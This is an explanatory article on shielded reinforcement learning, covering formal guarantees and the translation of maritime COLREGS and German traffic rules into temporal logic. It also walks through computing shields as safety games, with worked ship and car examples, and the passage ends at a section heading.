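# Shielded reinforcement learning that provably obeys traffic rules at sea and on the road

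## What does it mean for a learning agent to obey a rule provably?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Researchers use it to steer cars, drones and ships, mostly in simulation. The method does not by itself make the program obey traffic rules. Shielded reinforcement learning adds a shield, which blocks any action that has not passed a check against a formal statement of the rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) combined shields with reinforcement learning, taking the idea of a shield from earlier work on software that must react correctly to any input. "Provably" means that the claim of compliance is based on a mathematical argument about every situation a model allows, including situations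 that never occurred in testing.

A container ship 175 metres long has to reach a goal area about 4.5 kilometres away while another vessel crosses its path. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) generated 2,000 simulated two-ship encounters, including crossings, to train and test such a ship. These encounters fall under the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS). In a crossing, the give-way vessel must turn clearly to the right to avoid a collision, while the stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed.

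### The agent and what it learns

The learning program, or agent, controls one of the two ships, the ego vessel. Every ten seconds it receives the state of the encounter, which in Krasowski and Althoff's set-up is a list of 27 numbers, including the ship's own speed and heading, the distance to the goal, and the distance and bearing of the other vessel. The agent then chooses one of 49 actions, of which one is an emergency manoeuvre and the rest are pairs of an acceleration and a turning rate. The simulator moves both ships forward and returns a reward, which is +50 for reaching the goal area, −50 for a collision and −25 for running out of time, plus smaller terms for events such as leaving the usual speed range. The policy, here a small neural network, determines which action the agent picks in each state. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward.

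The learning problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. ("Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action.) The function r gives the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. This objective is an average over many voyages, but a ship must obey the COLREGS on every voyage.

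At the start the agent knows neither T nor r. It learns about them by trying actions, which an untrained policy chooses more or less at random. Suppose the ego vessel is the stand-on vessel. Only one of the 49 actions holds course and speed, so a uniformly random choice will be a different action with probability 48/49.

Even when an agent stops exploring and only takes the action it has learned to rate best, it has no guarantee of safety, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Krasowski and Althoff's unshielded agents collided in about 5% of training episodes, and that rate hardly changed over three million training steps, although by the end the agents were reaching the goal about 90% of the time. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a grid world with lava, where the unshielded agent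 settled at a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety condition throughout training. Continued exploration explains some of these accidents, but not all of them, since the unshielded ships still collided in tests after training had ended.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

Methods called safe reinforcement learning differ widely in what they guarantee, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts them into three grades.

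Soft constraints are the weakest grade. The designer writes the rules into the reward, as a penalty for violations, or into a constrained optimisation, where the agent maximises reward while keeping some measure of violation under a limit. The agent can still take any action. The advantage is that nobody needs a model of the ship or the sea, because the agent learns about danger from experience. But breaking a rule can sometimes increase the total reward. With the rewards above, two voyages that both run out of time total −50. A policy that turns one into an arrival and the other into a collision brings the total to 0, so training favours that policy, leaving aside discounting and the smaller terms. A larger collision penalty means that more arrivals are needed to offset a collision, but enough arrivals still can. Krasowski and colleagues add that designers get rewards wrong, and that a policy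 trained on a correct reward can still fail in states unlike those it met in training.

Probabilistic guarantees bound the chance of a violation. A shield can check every move and still break the bound, as an example from Könighofer and colleagues shows. An agent makes four moves, and at each one it may choose a harmless action or an action with a 10% risk of disaster. The total risk must not exceed 10%. If the shield checks at each move only whether the agent could still meet the bound by behaving harmlessly from then on, it will permit the risky action every time. An agent that takes it four times meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) presents a better shield, whose probabilistic guarantee holds in training as well as in testing, provided the safety-relevant dynamics are known. However, *Shields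 to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always enforce such a bound and also leave unchanged every policy that already meets it.

A hard guarantee means that the agent never breaks the rule, in training or in deployment. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for this level of guarantee, and they exclude methods that verify a policy only after training. A hard guarantee requires prior knowledge in the form of a safety model, a simplified description of the vehicle and its surroundings that still covers everything safety-relevant the real system can do. Krasowski and Althoff aim for a hard guarantee with their shielded ship.

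### Rules as formulas about time

Before anyone can prove that a ship obeys a rule, the rule needs a form that a computer can evaluate. Traffic rules are mostly about sequences of events. A ship that is turning right at this moment may be complying or in breach, depending on what happened a minute ago. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express this. Its building blocks are predicates, yes-or-no conditions computed from the traffic state, such as "these two vessels are on a collision course". A formula is then true or false of a whole run of the system, and four operators do most of the work. (In the table, ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then".)

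| Operator | When it is true | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | G safe_distance: the car always keeps enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | F at_goal: the ship reaches its goal area at some point |
| p U q (until) | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | no_turning U ¬stand_on: the ship does not turn until it has ceased to be the stand-on vessel |
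| X p (next) | p holds at the next step | red_light ⇒ X braking: if the light is red now, the car is braking one step later |

The safe-distance example comes from section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, uses the same section as its worked example. Operators can be nested and can carry a time window. For example, a much simplified form of the give-way vessel's duty in a crossing is G(crossing ⇒ F[0, 130 s] right_turn), which means that whenever a crossing encounter arises, the vessel turns right within 130 seconds. Krasowski and Althoff allow 60 of those seconds for reacting and 70 for manoeuvring.

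That time window determines whether a shield can enforce the rule at all, because it affects whether the rule is a safety property or a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction precise. A safety property says that something bad never happens, such as "The ship never collides." Formally, every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, such as "The ship eventually reaches its goal." Formally, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. Even a ship that has drifted for a thousand hours has not violated this property, because it might still arrive.

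"Until" combines a safety property and a liveness property. The stand-on rule in the table contains both: a safety property (no turning while the duty lasts) and a liveness property (the duty ends at some point). The ego vessel cannot make the duty end just by not turning. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

A shield works step by step and has to block a violation before it occurs, so it needs violations that occur at an identifiable moment, which a deadline provides. With ten-second steps, "turn within 130 seconds" gives the agent 14 chances to turn, one now and one at each of the next 13 steps. If it hasn't turned by the last of these, it has broken the rule, and a later turn can't undo that. The deadline therefore changes "something good must happen" into "130 seconds must never pass without a turn", which is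 a safety property.

By the same reasoning, "reach the goal within 1,700 seconds", the length of one of Krasowski and Althoff's episodes, would also count as a safety property. Their shield enforces only the collision rules, and they rely on the reward to get the agent to the goal.

### The shield loop and the induction behind it

In each round of shielded learning, the environment (the simulator, or one day a real ship) passes the current state to the agent and the shield. The shield works out which actions it can verify against the specification, a formal statement of which behaviours over time the rules allow. The agent picks one of these verified actions, and the environment executes it and returns a reward and the next state. The agent then updates its policy before the next round. In a common variant, the agent picks first and the shield replaces an unverified choice with a verified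 one.

The actions that the shield has checked and allows in the present state form the verified action set. Krasowski and colleagues place it inside two larger sets:

verified actions ⊆ truly safe actions ⊆ all actions

As long as the safety model covers what the real ships do, the first inclusion means that the shield may block a safe action but cannot let an unsafe one through. For example, a shield that accounts for every turn the other ship could make will forbid a close pass that would have been harmless because the other crew was going to hold its course. The agent then loses time and may not reach its goal.

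How does a shield establish that an action is safe? Looking one step ahead is not enough. In normal operation Krasowski and Althoff's ship can slow down by at most 0.048 metres per second squared, so from 7 metres per second it needs about 146 seconds and 510 metres to stop. Plenty of actions are harmless for the next ten seconds and leave the ship with no way out afterwards. (Alshiekh and colleagues make the point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything looks wrong.) The definition of a verified action therefore has two conditions. An action is verified in a state only if every next state that it could lead to under the safety model

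- satisfies the specification, and
- has at least one verified action of its own.

The guarantee then follows by induction. Start the ship in a state that satisfies the specification and has a verified action, and let the agent take any verified action there. By the first condition, the next state is within the rules, whichever of the possible next states it turns out to be. By the second, the agent again has a verified action to take. So the ship is back in the situation it started from, one step later, and the argument repeats until the voyage ends. (In the very last state the second condition can lapse, since no further action follows.)

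Computing the set takes some work because its definition refers to itself. One method works backwards from the forbidden states. Another predicts a limited time ahead and requires the prediction to end in a region from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely.

The guarantee does not depend on the policy, so it holds even if the network is untrained or always picks the worst verified action. It therefore covers training, which tests of the finished agent cannot. It requires a verified starting state, a correct safety model, and a verified action set that is never empty. To meet the last condition for the ship, Krasowski and Althoff tuned the timing parameters of their rules by hand so that a give-way manoeuvre is available before an emergency arises, but they leave a proof that this always works to future research.

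### Legal safety

The induction works for any safety property, but the chosen property must leave the agent a verified action to start from. "No collision, ever" does not guarantee one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car surrounded by other cars. Nothing it does can prevent one of them from driving into it, so a shield built for this property would find no verified action, and the induction could not start.

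Researchers therefore settle for legal safety. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) define this for cars as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The guarantee concerns the ego vehicle's conduct, so it still holds if someone else breaks the rules and hits the vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want the car to be cautious enough to compensate for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

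The COLREGS have a similar requirement. If the give-way vessel does nothing, the stand-on vessel must eventually manoeuvre in a way that minimises the risk of collision, so obeying the rules at sea includes responding to another vessel's breach. The convention does not define "minimise", and Krasowski and Althoff say they cannot verify this part of their ship's behaviour. They prove compliance only with the rules as they formalised them. Their shielded ships also never collided in training or testing, but they observed this in simulation and did not prove it.

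## How does a traffic rule become a formula?

A shield guarantees compliance with a formula, which somebody has to write from a legal text. The COLREGS were written for mariners, who can recognize a crossing by sight, but a program needs every term defined as a calculation on positions, headings and speeds. The legal text specifies only a few of these calculations. The translator has to choose the rest, and some of these choices change what counts as a violation.

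### What the COLREGS require of two ships

Krasowski and Althoff limit themselves to two power-driven vessels on the open sea. For two such vessels that can see each other and risk colliding, the rules reprinted in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* distinguish three encounters:

- Head-on (Rule 14). The ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Both must turn to starboard, which is to the right, so that they pass port side to port side.
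- Crossing (Rule 15). The ship that has the other on its own starboard side must give way, and should avoid passing in front of the other if circumstances allow.
- Overtaking (Rule 13). A ship coming up from behind must keep out of the way until it is past and clear. "From behind" means from a direction more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, the line that points straight out from its side.

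Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to act early and substantially, and under Rule 8 any change of course or speed must be large enough for the other ship to notice. Rule 17 sets out three stages for the stand-on vessel. It must first hold its course and speed, it may manoeuvre once it is clear that the other ship is not giving way, and it must manoeuvre once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

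The 22.5 degrees is the only number in any of these rules.

### The crossing rule, piece by piece

The crossing formula in the previous section was a simplified one. In full, with the parameter values filled in, Krasowski and Althoff write it like this (∧ means "and"):

G( persistent_crossing ⇒ ( F[0 s, 130 s] crossing_manoeuvre ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] ¬collision_possible ) )

The other predicates build on collision_possible, which is true if the ships would come too close when both hold course and speed. To compute it, the program draws a circle around the other vessel and two lines from the ego vessel that just touch the circle. The ships are on a collision course if the ego vessel's velocity relative to the other vessel points between the lines, and therefore into the circle, and if the relative speed is high enough to cover the distance between the ships within 420 seconds. Two ships crossing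 at right angles at 15 knots (7.7 metres per second) have a relative speed of 7.7 × √2, or about 10.9 metres per second, so the predicate can first become true when they are about 4.6 kilometres apart. Krasowski and Althoff make the circle large enough that passing within two ship lengths also counts as a collision course.

A crossing in which the ego vessel must give way requires that the two vessels are on a collision course, that the other vessel is on the ego vessel's right, and that the other vessel's bow points across towards the left.

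The predicate persistent_crossing is true when there is no crossing now but there will be one at every step from the next until 60 seconds later. It marks the start of an encounter and ignores encounters that end by themselves within a minute. Because the ship cannot observe the future, the program predicts it by assuming that both vessels hold course and speed. The 60 seconds are the time a human operator would need to decide whether the encounter will last, not a person's reaction time.

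Once the condition is true, the ship has 130 seconds to complete a turn of at least 20 degrees to starboard, counted from the start of the encounter. At 0.018 radians per second, the highest turning rate the agent may use in normal operation, this takes about 19 seconds, so the deadline leaves plenty of time. At some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the condition becomes true, the ships must no longer be on a collision course.

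The formula needs both parts. Without the first, a ship could end the collision course with a change of speed too slight for the other crew to notice. Without the second, it could turn by 20 degrees even when that is too little to clear the other ship. The second part requires the ship to be clear for only a single moment, but if it then turned back towards the other vessel, a new crossing would begin, and the whole duty would apply again if that crossing lasted a minute.

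The formula and the legal text still differ in places. Rule 8 lets a ship avoid a collision by slowing down or stopping, but only a turn satisfies the formula. This makes the formula stricter than the law, which doesn't undermine a proof of compliance but leaves the agent fewer options. The formula is laxer in other places. It has no term for passing in front of the other ship, which Rule 15 discourages, although a turn to the right will often take the ship behind the other one. The formula for the stand-on vessel checks only that the heading stays within 10 degrees, while the law also requires constant speed. The shield enforces constant speed as well, since it permits a stand-on vessel only to hold its heading and speed.

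### Which numbers come from the law

Most of these formulas come from *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021), in which Krasowski and Althoff published what they believe to be the first version of the COLREGS in temporal logic. They based the parameters on the convention and on expert knowledge, though the convention supplied very little.

| Quantity | Value in 2024 | Origin |
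|---|---|---|
| Where the sector behind a ship begins | 112.5° from the bow, on either side | Law: Rule 13, 22.5° behind the beam |
| "Ahead or nearly ahead" | within 5° of the bow | Authors' choice; other researchers use 5° or 10° |
| Reaction time | 60 s | Authors' choice |
| Manoeuvre time | 70 s | Authors' choice; 60 s in 2021 |
| Turn that another crew will notice | at least 20° | Authors' choice |
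| Turn that still counts as holding course | less than 10° | Authors' choice |
| Look-ahead for a collision course | 420 s | Authors' choice |

The change in manoeuvre time affects which turns comply. In 2021 the deadline for the turn was 60 + 60 = 120 seconds, so a ship that completes its turn after 130 seconds would have broken the 2021 rule but obeys the 2024 rule, under the same convention. Krasowski and Althoff regard adjustable parameters as an advantage, since the values for the open sea may be too cautious near the shore. That seems right, but "provably compliant" then means compliant for one setting of the parameters.

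### Which rule wins

The formulas for head-on and overtaking encounters have the same shape as the one for crossings, except that an overtaking ship may turn to either side. The stand-on rule is the "until" formula from the previous section. For the last stage of Rule 17, Krasowski and Althoff added an emergency rule in 2024. If an emergency arises, the ship must carry out an emergency manoeuvre until the emergency is over. (A separate calculation, which belongs to the checking of a ship's actions, detects the emergency.)

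These rules can conflict. In an emergency, a stand-on vessel would have to hold its course under one rule and evade under another. Krasowski and Althoff therefore use a rulebook, which is a set of formal rules with an order of priority. The emergency rule comes first, then the three give-way rules with equal rank, and then the stand-on rule. While a higher rule applies, the ship does not have to satisfy a lower one that contradicts it.

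The give-way rules can have equal rank because Krasowski and Althoff prove that two given ships can be in only one kind of encounter at a time. The proof is mostly geometric, since the other ship cannot be in front and on the right at once. They also specify that once a give-way duty begins, it suspends the other give-way duties until the ships are no longer on a collision course.

The last part of the stand-on rule is more doubtful. Krasowski and Althoff justify it by noting that the other vessel may change course and so make the ego vessel the give-way vessel. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, object that this may breach Rule 13(d). Suppose a faster ship comes up from behind and to the right. The ego vessel is being overtaken, so it must hold its course. As the faster ship draws level, it moves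 from the sector behind the ego vessel into the sector on the ego vessel's right. If the faster ship's bow points slightly to the left, the predicates now describe a crossing in which the ego vessel must give way. Under Rule 13(d), however, a change of bearing does not turn an overtaking ship into a crossing ship, and the faster ship must keep clear until it is past. The objection looks correct for this case. An "until" formula in temporal logic could probably fix the problem by keeping the overtaken ship in the stand-on role until the other has passed.

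Pedersen and colleagues, who work at the ship classification company DNV, also represent the middle stage of Rule 17, which the 2024 rulebook leaves out. In this stage, the stand-on vessel may act but doesn't have to. They draw regions around the ship according to the time left until the closest approach. With their example values, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once the other ship is within seven minutes, must do so within five, and should never let it come within two.

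### The formulas on recorded ship tracks

One way to check a formalisation is to test whether competent crews obey it. Large ships broadcast their positions by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), and a public archive, Marine Cadastre, keeps the messages from US coastal waters. For their 2021 paper, Krasowski and Althoff used the archive's January 2019 data on 1,298 vessels in three open-sea areas: 364 off Florida, 447 off the middle of the East Coast and 487 off the upper West Coast.

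They looked for ships whose tracks came within 0.03 degrees of latitude or longitude of each other in a ten-minute window, and excluded stationary ships. AIS messages arrive at irregular times, so they interpolated the tracks to common ten-second steps. The resulting scenes had two to four ships and lasted 10 to 106 minutes. A program then evaluated six formulas for each ship against every other ship in its scene. Two of the formulas differ from those in the later rulebook. One forbade any course that would lead to a collision in less than 300 seconds, and the other concerned safe speed.

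Between 98% and 100% of the ships obeyed each rule, with similar figures in all three areas. On average, 98% obeyed all six rules, so roughly 26 ships broke at least one.

Krasowski and Althoff published no breakdown of the violations, so we don't know what those 26 did wrong. Some may be real breaches by the crew. Others could come from the data, since interpolation can shift a track away from the true path. Scenes with more than two ships can also create contradictory duties, and the 120-second deadline may be too short for some crews who were acting properly. Separating these causes would require checking the encounters one by one.

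The result shows that the formulas rarely classify ordinary behaviour at sea as a violation. It is weaker evidence that they detect bad behaviour, because an "if … then" formula counts as satisfied whenever its "if" part is false.

### Rules that a ship satisfies by doing nothing

In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. A ship that never has another vessel crossing from its right therefore satisfies the crossing rule, whatever it does. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. In the AIS study, every ship that never had to give way counted as obeying all three give-way rules, and Krasowski and Althoff did not report how many ships ever had to. In a later paper, they searched data from the same month and the same three areas for critical encounters, where two paths cross and the ships come within 5 kilometres, and found 49. They filtered the data differently, so the two studies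 do not match exactly, but most of the 98% was probably vacuous.

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, trained an unshielded agent on random two-ship encounters, with a penalty for breaking the give-way rules, and tested it in 10,000 new ones. It complied in 95.7% of them. But the rules required it to give way in only 21.0%, and in those it complied 78.3% of the time.

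Counting empty cases can also make a better agent look almost the same as a worse one. Müller and colleagues trained further agents on encounters that an optimisation program had constructed to make them break the rules. Across all tests, these agents complied in 96.3% to 96.6% of cases, less than one percentage point above the first agent. With the empty cases removed, they complied in 89% to 90%, more than ten points above the first agent. They also reached their goals less often, in about 45% of the tests against 75% for the first agent. Any report of a compliance rate for a conditional rule therefore needs to include the share of cases in which the condition arose.

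### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict does not distinguish a ship that met its deadline comfortably from one that barely made it. Robustness is a number saying by how much a behaviour satisfies or violates a formula. It is positive if the formula holds and negative if the behaviour violates it. Signal temporal logic, a variant of temporal logic for measured quantities, defines it from the bottom up:

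- For a predicate such as "the ship has turned at least 20 degrees", the robustness is the margin. A turn of 26 degrees gives +6, and a turn of 15 degrees gives −5.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, because the weaker part decides, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

These steps turn a rule into one number for a whole voyage. One difficulty is that "and" may have to compare a margin in degrees with a margin in metres, so the choice of units determines which one counts. Müller and colleagues convert all margins into seconds, for instance by dividing a distance by the ship's top speed, so the number is roughly how soon a predicate could change in the worst case.

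The other difficulty is again empty satisfaction. "If p then q" means "not p, or q", so its robustness is the larger of the margin by which the condition fails and the margin by which the duty is met. A ship alone on the ocean gets a high score because the condition fails by a wide margin. Müller and colleagues therefore compute the two margins separately. To construct a difficult encounter, their program first lowers the margin by which the condition fails until the agent has to give way, then lowers the margin on the duty until the agent breaks the rule.

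Researchers in this field use robustness mainly to search for failures. Torben and colleagues (2023) formalised part of the COLREGS in signal temporal logic to test ship controllers in simulation, and used the scores of earlier tests to choose the next one. Pedersen and colleagues build on that work and cover Rules 2, 6, 8 and 13 to 17, scaling every score to between −1 and 1. Robustness has a natural pass mark at zero, whereas older scoring schemes by Woerner and by Hagen ran from 0 to 1, and neither author defined an acceptable score.

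However, the pass mark is only as meaningful as the regions and thresholds it depends on. Pedersen and colleagues simulated an encounter with two other ships in which the tested ship sailed a full circle before turning to starboard. Every score was positive, including 1.00 for the stand-on rule, although the scores for Rules 8 and 15 towards one of the ships were only 0.01. Pedersen and colleagues describe their parameter values as suggestions and say further work must find suitable ones.

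The shields described so far only have to determine whether an action can lead to a violation, so they do not need robustness.

### Keeping a safe distance on the road

Road rules are translated in the same way. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) surveyed earlier work and found no comprehensive formalised set of traffic rules. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) formalised the rules for German motorways. It drew on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions as well as the German road traffic regulations, because the regulations alone do not settle the details.

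*SanDRA* expresses the safe-distance rule from section 4(1) of the regulations as G(precedes ⇒ keeps_safe_distance), which means that whenever another vehicle is ahead, the gap to it must exceed a distance d. The remaining step is to calculate d.

Let the car in front drive at speed v_f and brake suddenly with deceleration a_f. A vehicle that brakes steadily from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so the front car stops after v_f²/(2a_f). The following car, at speed v_r, first travels v_r·t during its reaction time t and then needs v_r²/(2a_r) to stop. It stays behind the front car if the gap is at least the difference:

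d = v_r·t + v_r²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f)

For example, a car might drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) behind another driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). If both brake at 8 metres per second squared and the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, then d = 15 + 56.25 − 39.06, or about 32 metres. The reaction time accounts for almost half of that distance. If both cars drive at 25 metres per second, their braking distances cancel and 12.5 metres are enough.

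This derivation compares only the places where the cars come to rest, which is sufficient as long as the following car's brakes are no stronger than those of the vehicle in front. Suppose the vehicle in front is a lorry that can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, with everything else as before. The formula now gives 8.75 metres. But the following car is still faster when the braking starts, and from that distance it would hit the lorry after about 1.4 seconds, while both are moving. It needs a gap of 12.5 metres. A shield built on the simple formula would approve the 8.75-metre gap, and its proof would be correct, but for a predicate that doesn't rule out this collision.

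Mistakes of this kind are a good reason to prove properties of the predicates as well. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) did so in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, using Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first stated the traffic rules with terms such as "maintains a safe distance" left undefined, then replaced each of these terms with a calculation they had verified. Isabelle can also generate code from the result, so a monitor can run the same definitions that the proofs cover.

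Even with the right distance, the rule is too strict. Suppose the car at 30 metres per second has plenty of room, and another car moves into its lane 20 metres ahead at 25 metres per second. The gap should be 32 metres, so the following car is now in violation and could not have prevented this. A shield enforcing the plain rule would find no compliant action. The formal rule therefore needs an exception that suspends the duty for a fixed time after another vehicle cuts in and requires the follower to restore the distance within that time.

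The follower can restore the safe distance quickly. If it brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, it slows to 25 metres per second in two seconds. The gap shrinks by another 5 metres, to 15 metres, but at equal speeds the required distance is only 12.5 metres, so the follower complies again. Legal safety guarantees only that the follower obeys the rules, so it may still hit the car that cut in if that car brakes hard during those two seconds.

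Intersections involve more kinds of rules at once. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cover intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. They use German regulations as their example but designed the predicates to be reusable for other countries' traffic laws.

### Words that resist translation

The calculation above skipped the word "generally" in Section 4(1). The distance must only "generally" be large enough, so a smaller gap is sometimes lawful, such as when pulling away after waiting in traffic. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) deals with this by writing a strict and a narrow version of the rule. Anyone who satisfies the strict version certainly complies with the law, and anyone who breaks the narrow version certainly violates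 it. The narrow version applies, for example, only outside convoys and above 10 metres per second. The formulas leave the cases between the two undecided. The strict version is the natural choice for a shield because the guarantee then holds under any reading of "generally", while a program that reports offences would need the narrow version.

The vaguest terms in the COLREGS have no comparable pair of formulas. Rule 6 requires every vessel to proceed at a "safe speed" and lists factors to consider, such as visibility, traffic density, stopping distance, wind and the limits of the radar. Krasowski and Althoff define a safe speed as anything between zero and the ship's maximum. Their simulated ship cannot exceed that maximum, so it always satisfies the rule, and they leave the rule out of the rulebook. This definition is defensible on an empty sea in clear weather, but full speed in fog would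 also satisfy the formula.

Pedersen and colleagues propose an upper speed limit that falls as visibility gets worse, traffic gets denser or the shore gets closer. Each factor is a number between 0 and 1, weighted by a coefficient. This is closer to the text of Rule 6. But the convention supplies no coefficients, so interpreting the rule's vague wording now means choosing numbers, which people can at least see and dispute.

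"Good seamanship" is even harder to formalise. Rule 8 requires due regard to it, and under Rule 2 a crew that follows the other rules is still at fault if it neglects a precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen. Krasowski and Althoff have no predicate for good seamanship. Pedersen and colleagues represent Rule 2 by a region around each ship whose size depends on how well the ship can manoeuvre, and require that the regions never overlap. This covers keeping one's distance, which is a small part of what a court might mean by seamanship. A ship could satisfy every formula in either system and still be at fault under Rule 2. Pedersen and colleagues plan to set their parameters better by analysing AIS records, interviewing experienced navigators and studying past accidents.

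## How is a shield computed from a formula?

A formula classifies whole runs as allowed or forbidden, but a shield has to permit or block each action before the rest of the run is known. Alshiekh and colleagues, in a method posted in 2017 and published in 2018, combine the formula with a rough model of the surroundings into a finite game and solve it before the agent takes its first step. The result is a table that lists the permitted actions for every state of the game. From then on, the shield only looks up the entry for the current state.

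### From the formula to an automaton

Computing a shield starts with translating the formula into a safety automaton, a machine that reads a run one step at a time and stores only as much of the past as the rule requires. It has a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a subset F of safe states, and a transition function δ, which gives the next state from the current state and the latest step of the run. Each step pairs an observation of the surroundings with the agent's action. A run obeys the rule if and only if the automaton stays in F throughout.

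The automaton for "Never cross the line on red" needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "error", because checking a step doesn't require remembering earlier ones. A rule with a deadline needs more states because its automaton has to count steps. Under the simplified give-way duty, a ship in a crossing has 14 chances to turn right. The automaton for this rule has a state for "no duty pending", thirteen states that count the steps without a turn, and an error state. A turn leads back to the first state. A fourteenth step without a turn leads to the error state, which has no outgoing transitions.

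This translation works only for safety properties, because a run never violates a liveness property at a specific step. In 2001, Kupferman and Vardi published a procedure that checks whether a formula expresses a safety property and, if so, builds the automaton.

### A rough model of the surroundings

The formula contains no physics, so the shield needs a safety model to account for physical limits, such as a fast car being unable to stop within a metre. In this method the safety model is a second automaton, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It reads the same pairs of observation and action as the first automaton. Its safe states represent everything the surroundings might do, and it moves to an error state only if it reads something the model excludes, such as a car jumping from speed 1 to speed 4 in one step.

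The only requirement on the abstraction is that no run of the real system ever drives it into its error state. It may, and usually does, allow behaviour that never occurs in reality. It needs no probabilities or rewards, and it can be finite even if the real system has infinitely many states.

### The game and its winning region

The rule automaton and the abstraction together form a two-player game between the environment and the agent. Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the abstraction. In each round, the environment picks an observation, the agent responds with an action, and both automata advance. The agent loses as soon as the rule automaton reaches its error state.

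Treating the surroundings as an opponent covers the worst case. If the model allows any chain of events that makes a violation unavoidable, the analysis assumes it will happen. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this ignores how likely events are and can be overly cautious, which is why probabilistic shields exist.

The winning region W is the set of all states from which the agent's player can avoid a violation forever, whatever the other player does. A program finds it by working backwards:

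1. Mark the error states of the rule automaton as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which some observation is possible after which all actions lead to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The procedure must end because there are finitely many states to mark, and the states left unmarked form W. In state g, after observation l, the shield permits exactly the actions a for which the next state δ(g, l, a) is in W.

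### A car at a red light

In an example small enough to solve by hand, a car is d cells from the stop line at a red light and has speed v. In each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 and then moves as many cells as its new speed. The speed ranges from 0 to 4 and the distance from 0 to 10, which gives 5 × 11 = 55 states. The light may turn green at some point or stay red forever. The car must not cross the line while the light is red, so d must not fall below zero during that time.

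| Speed v | Distances marked in round 1 | Added in round 2 | Added in round 3 | Smallest distance in the winning region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | none | none | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | none | none | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | none | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

Braking is always the best choice here, since holding speed or accelerating leaves the car faster and closer to the line. At speed 3 and distance 1, even braking to speed 2 takes the car over the line, so the first round marks this state. At speed 3 and distance 2, braking leads to speed 2 at distance 0. The first round marked that state too, so the second round marks speed 3 at distance 2. The fourth round marks no new states, so the program stops with 10 states marked. The other 45 form the winning region.

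The last column follows a formula. A car that brakes as hard as it can from speed v covers (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 cells before it stops, so the winning region is

d ≥ v(v−1)/2.

A car inside this region can always stay in it by braking. Its new distance is then d − (v−1), which is at least v(v−1)/2 − (v−1) = (v−1)(v−2)/2, the distance it needs at its new speed.

Now put the car at distance 4 with speed 2.

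| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance needed at the new speed | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake (−1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | allows it |
| Hold speed (0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | allows it |
| Accelerate (+1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | forbids it |

A one-step check would allow the car to accelerate, because at distance 1 it has not yet crossed the line. On the next step, even with full braking, the car would move two cells and cross it.

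If the agent holds its speed instead, it arrives at distance 2 with speed 2, where the shield allows only braking. Braking brings it to distance 1 and speed 1, where it can either stop or roll up to the line and stop at distance 0. The shield allows both, and the agent can learn from its reward which is better.

### Correctness and minimal interference

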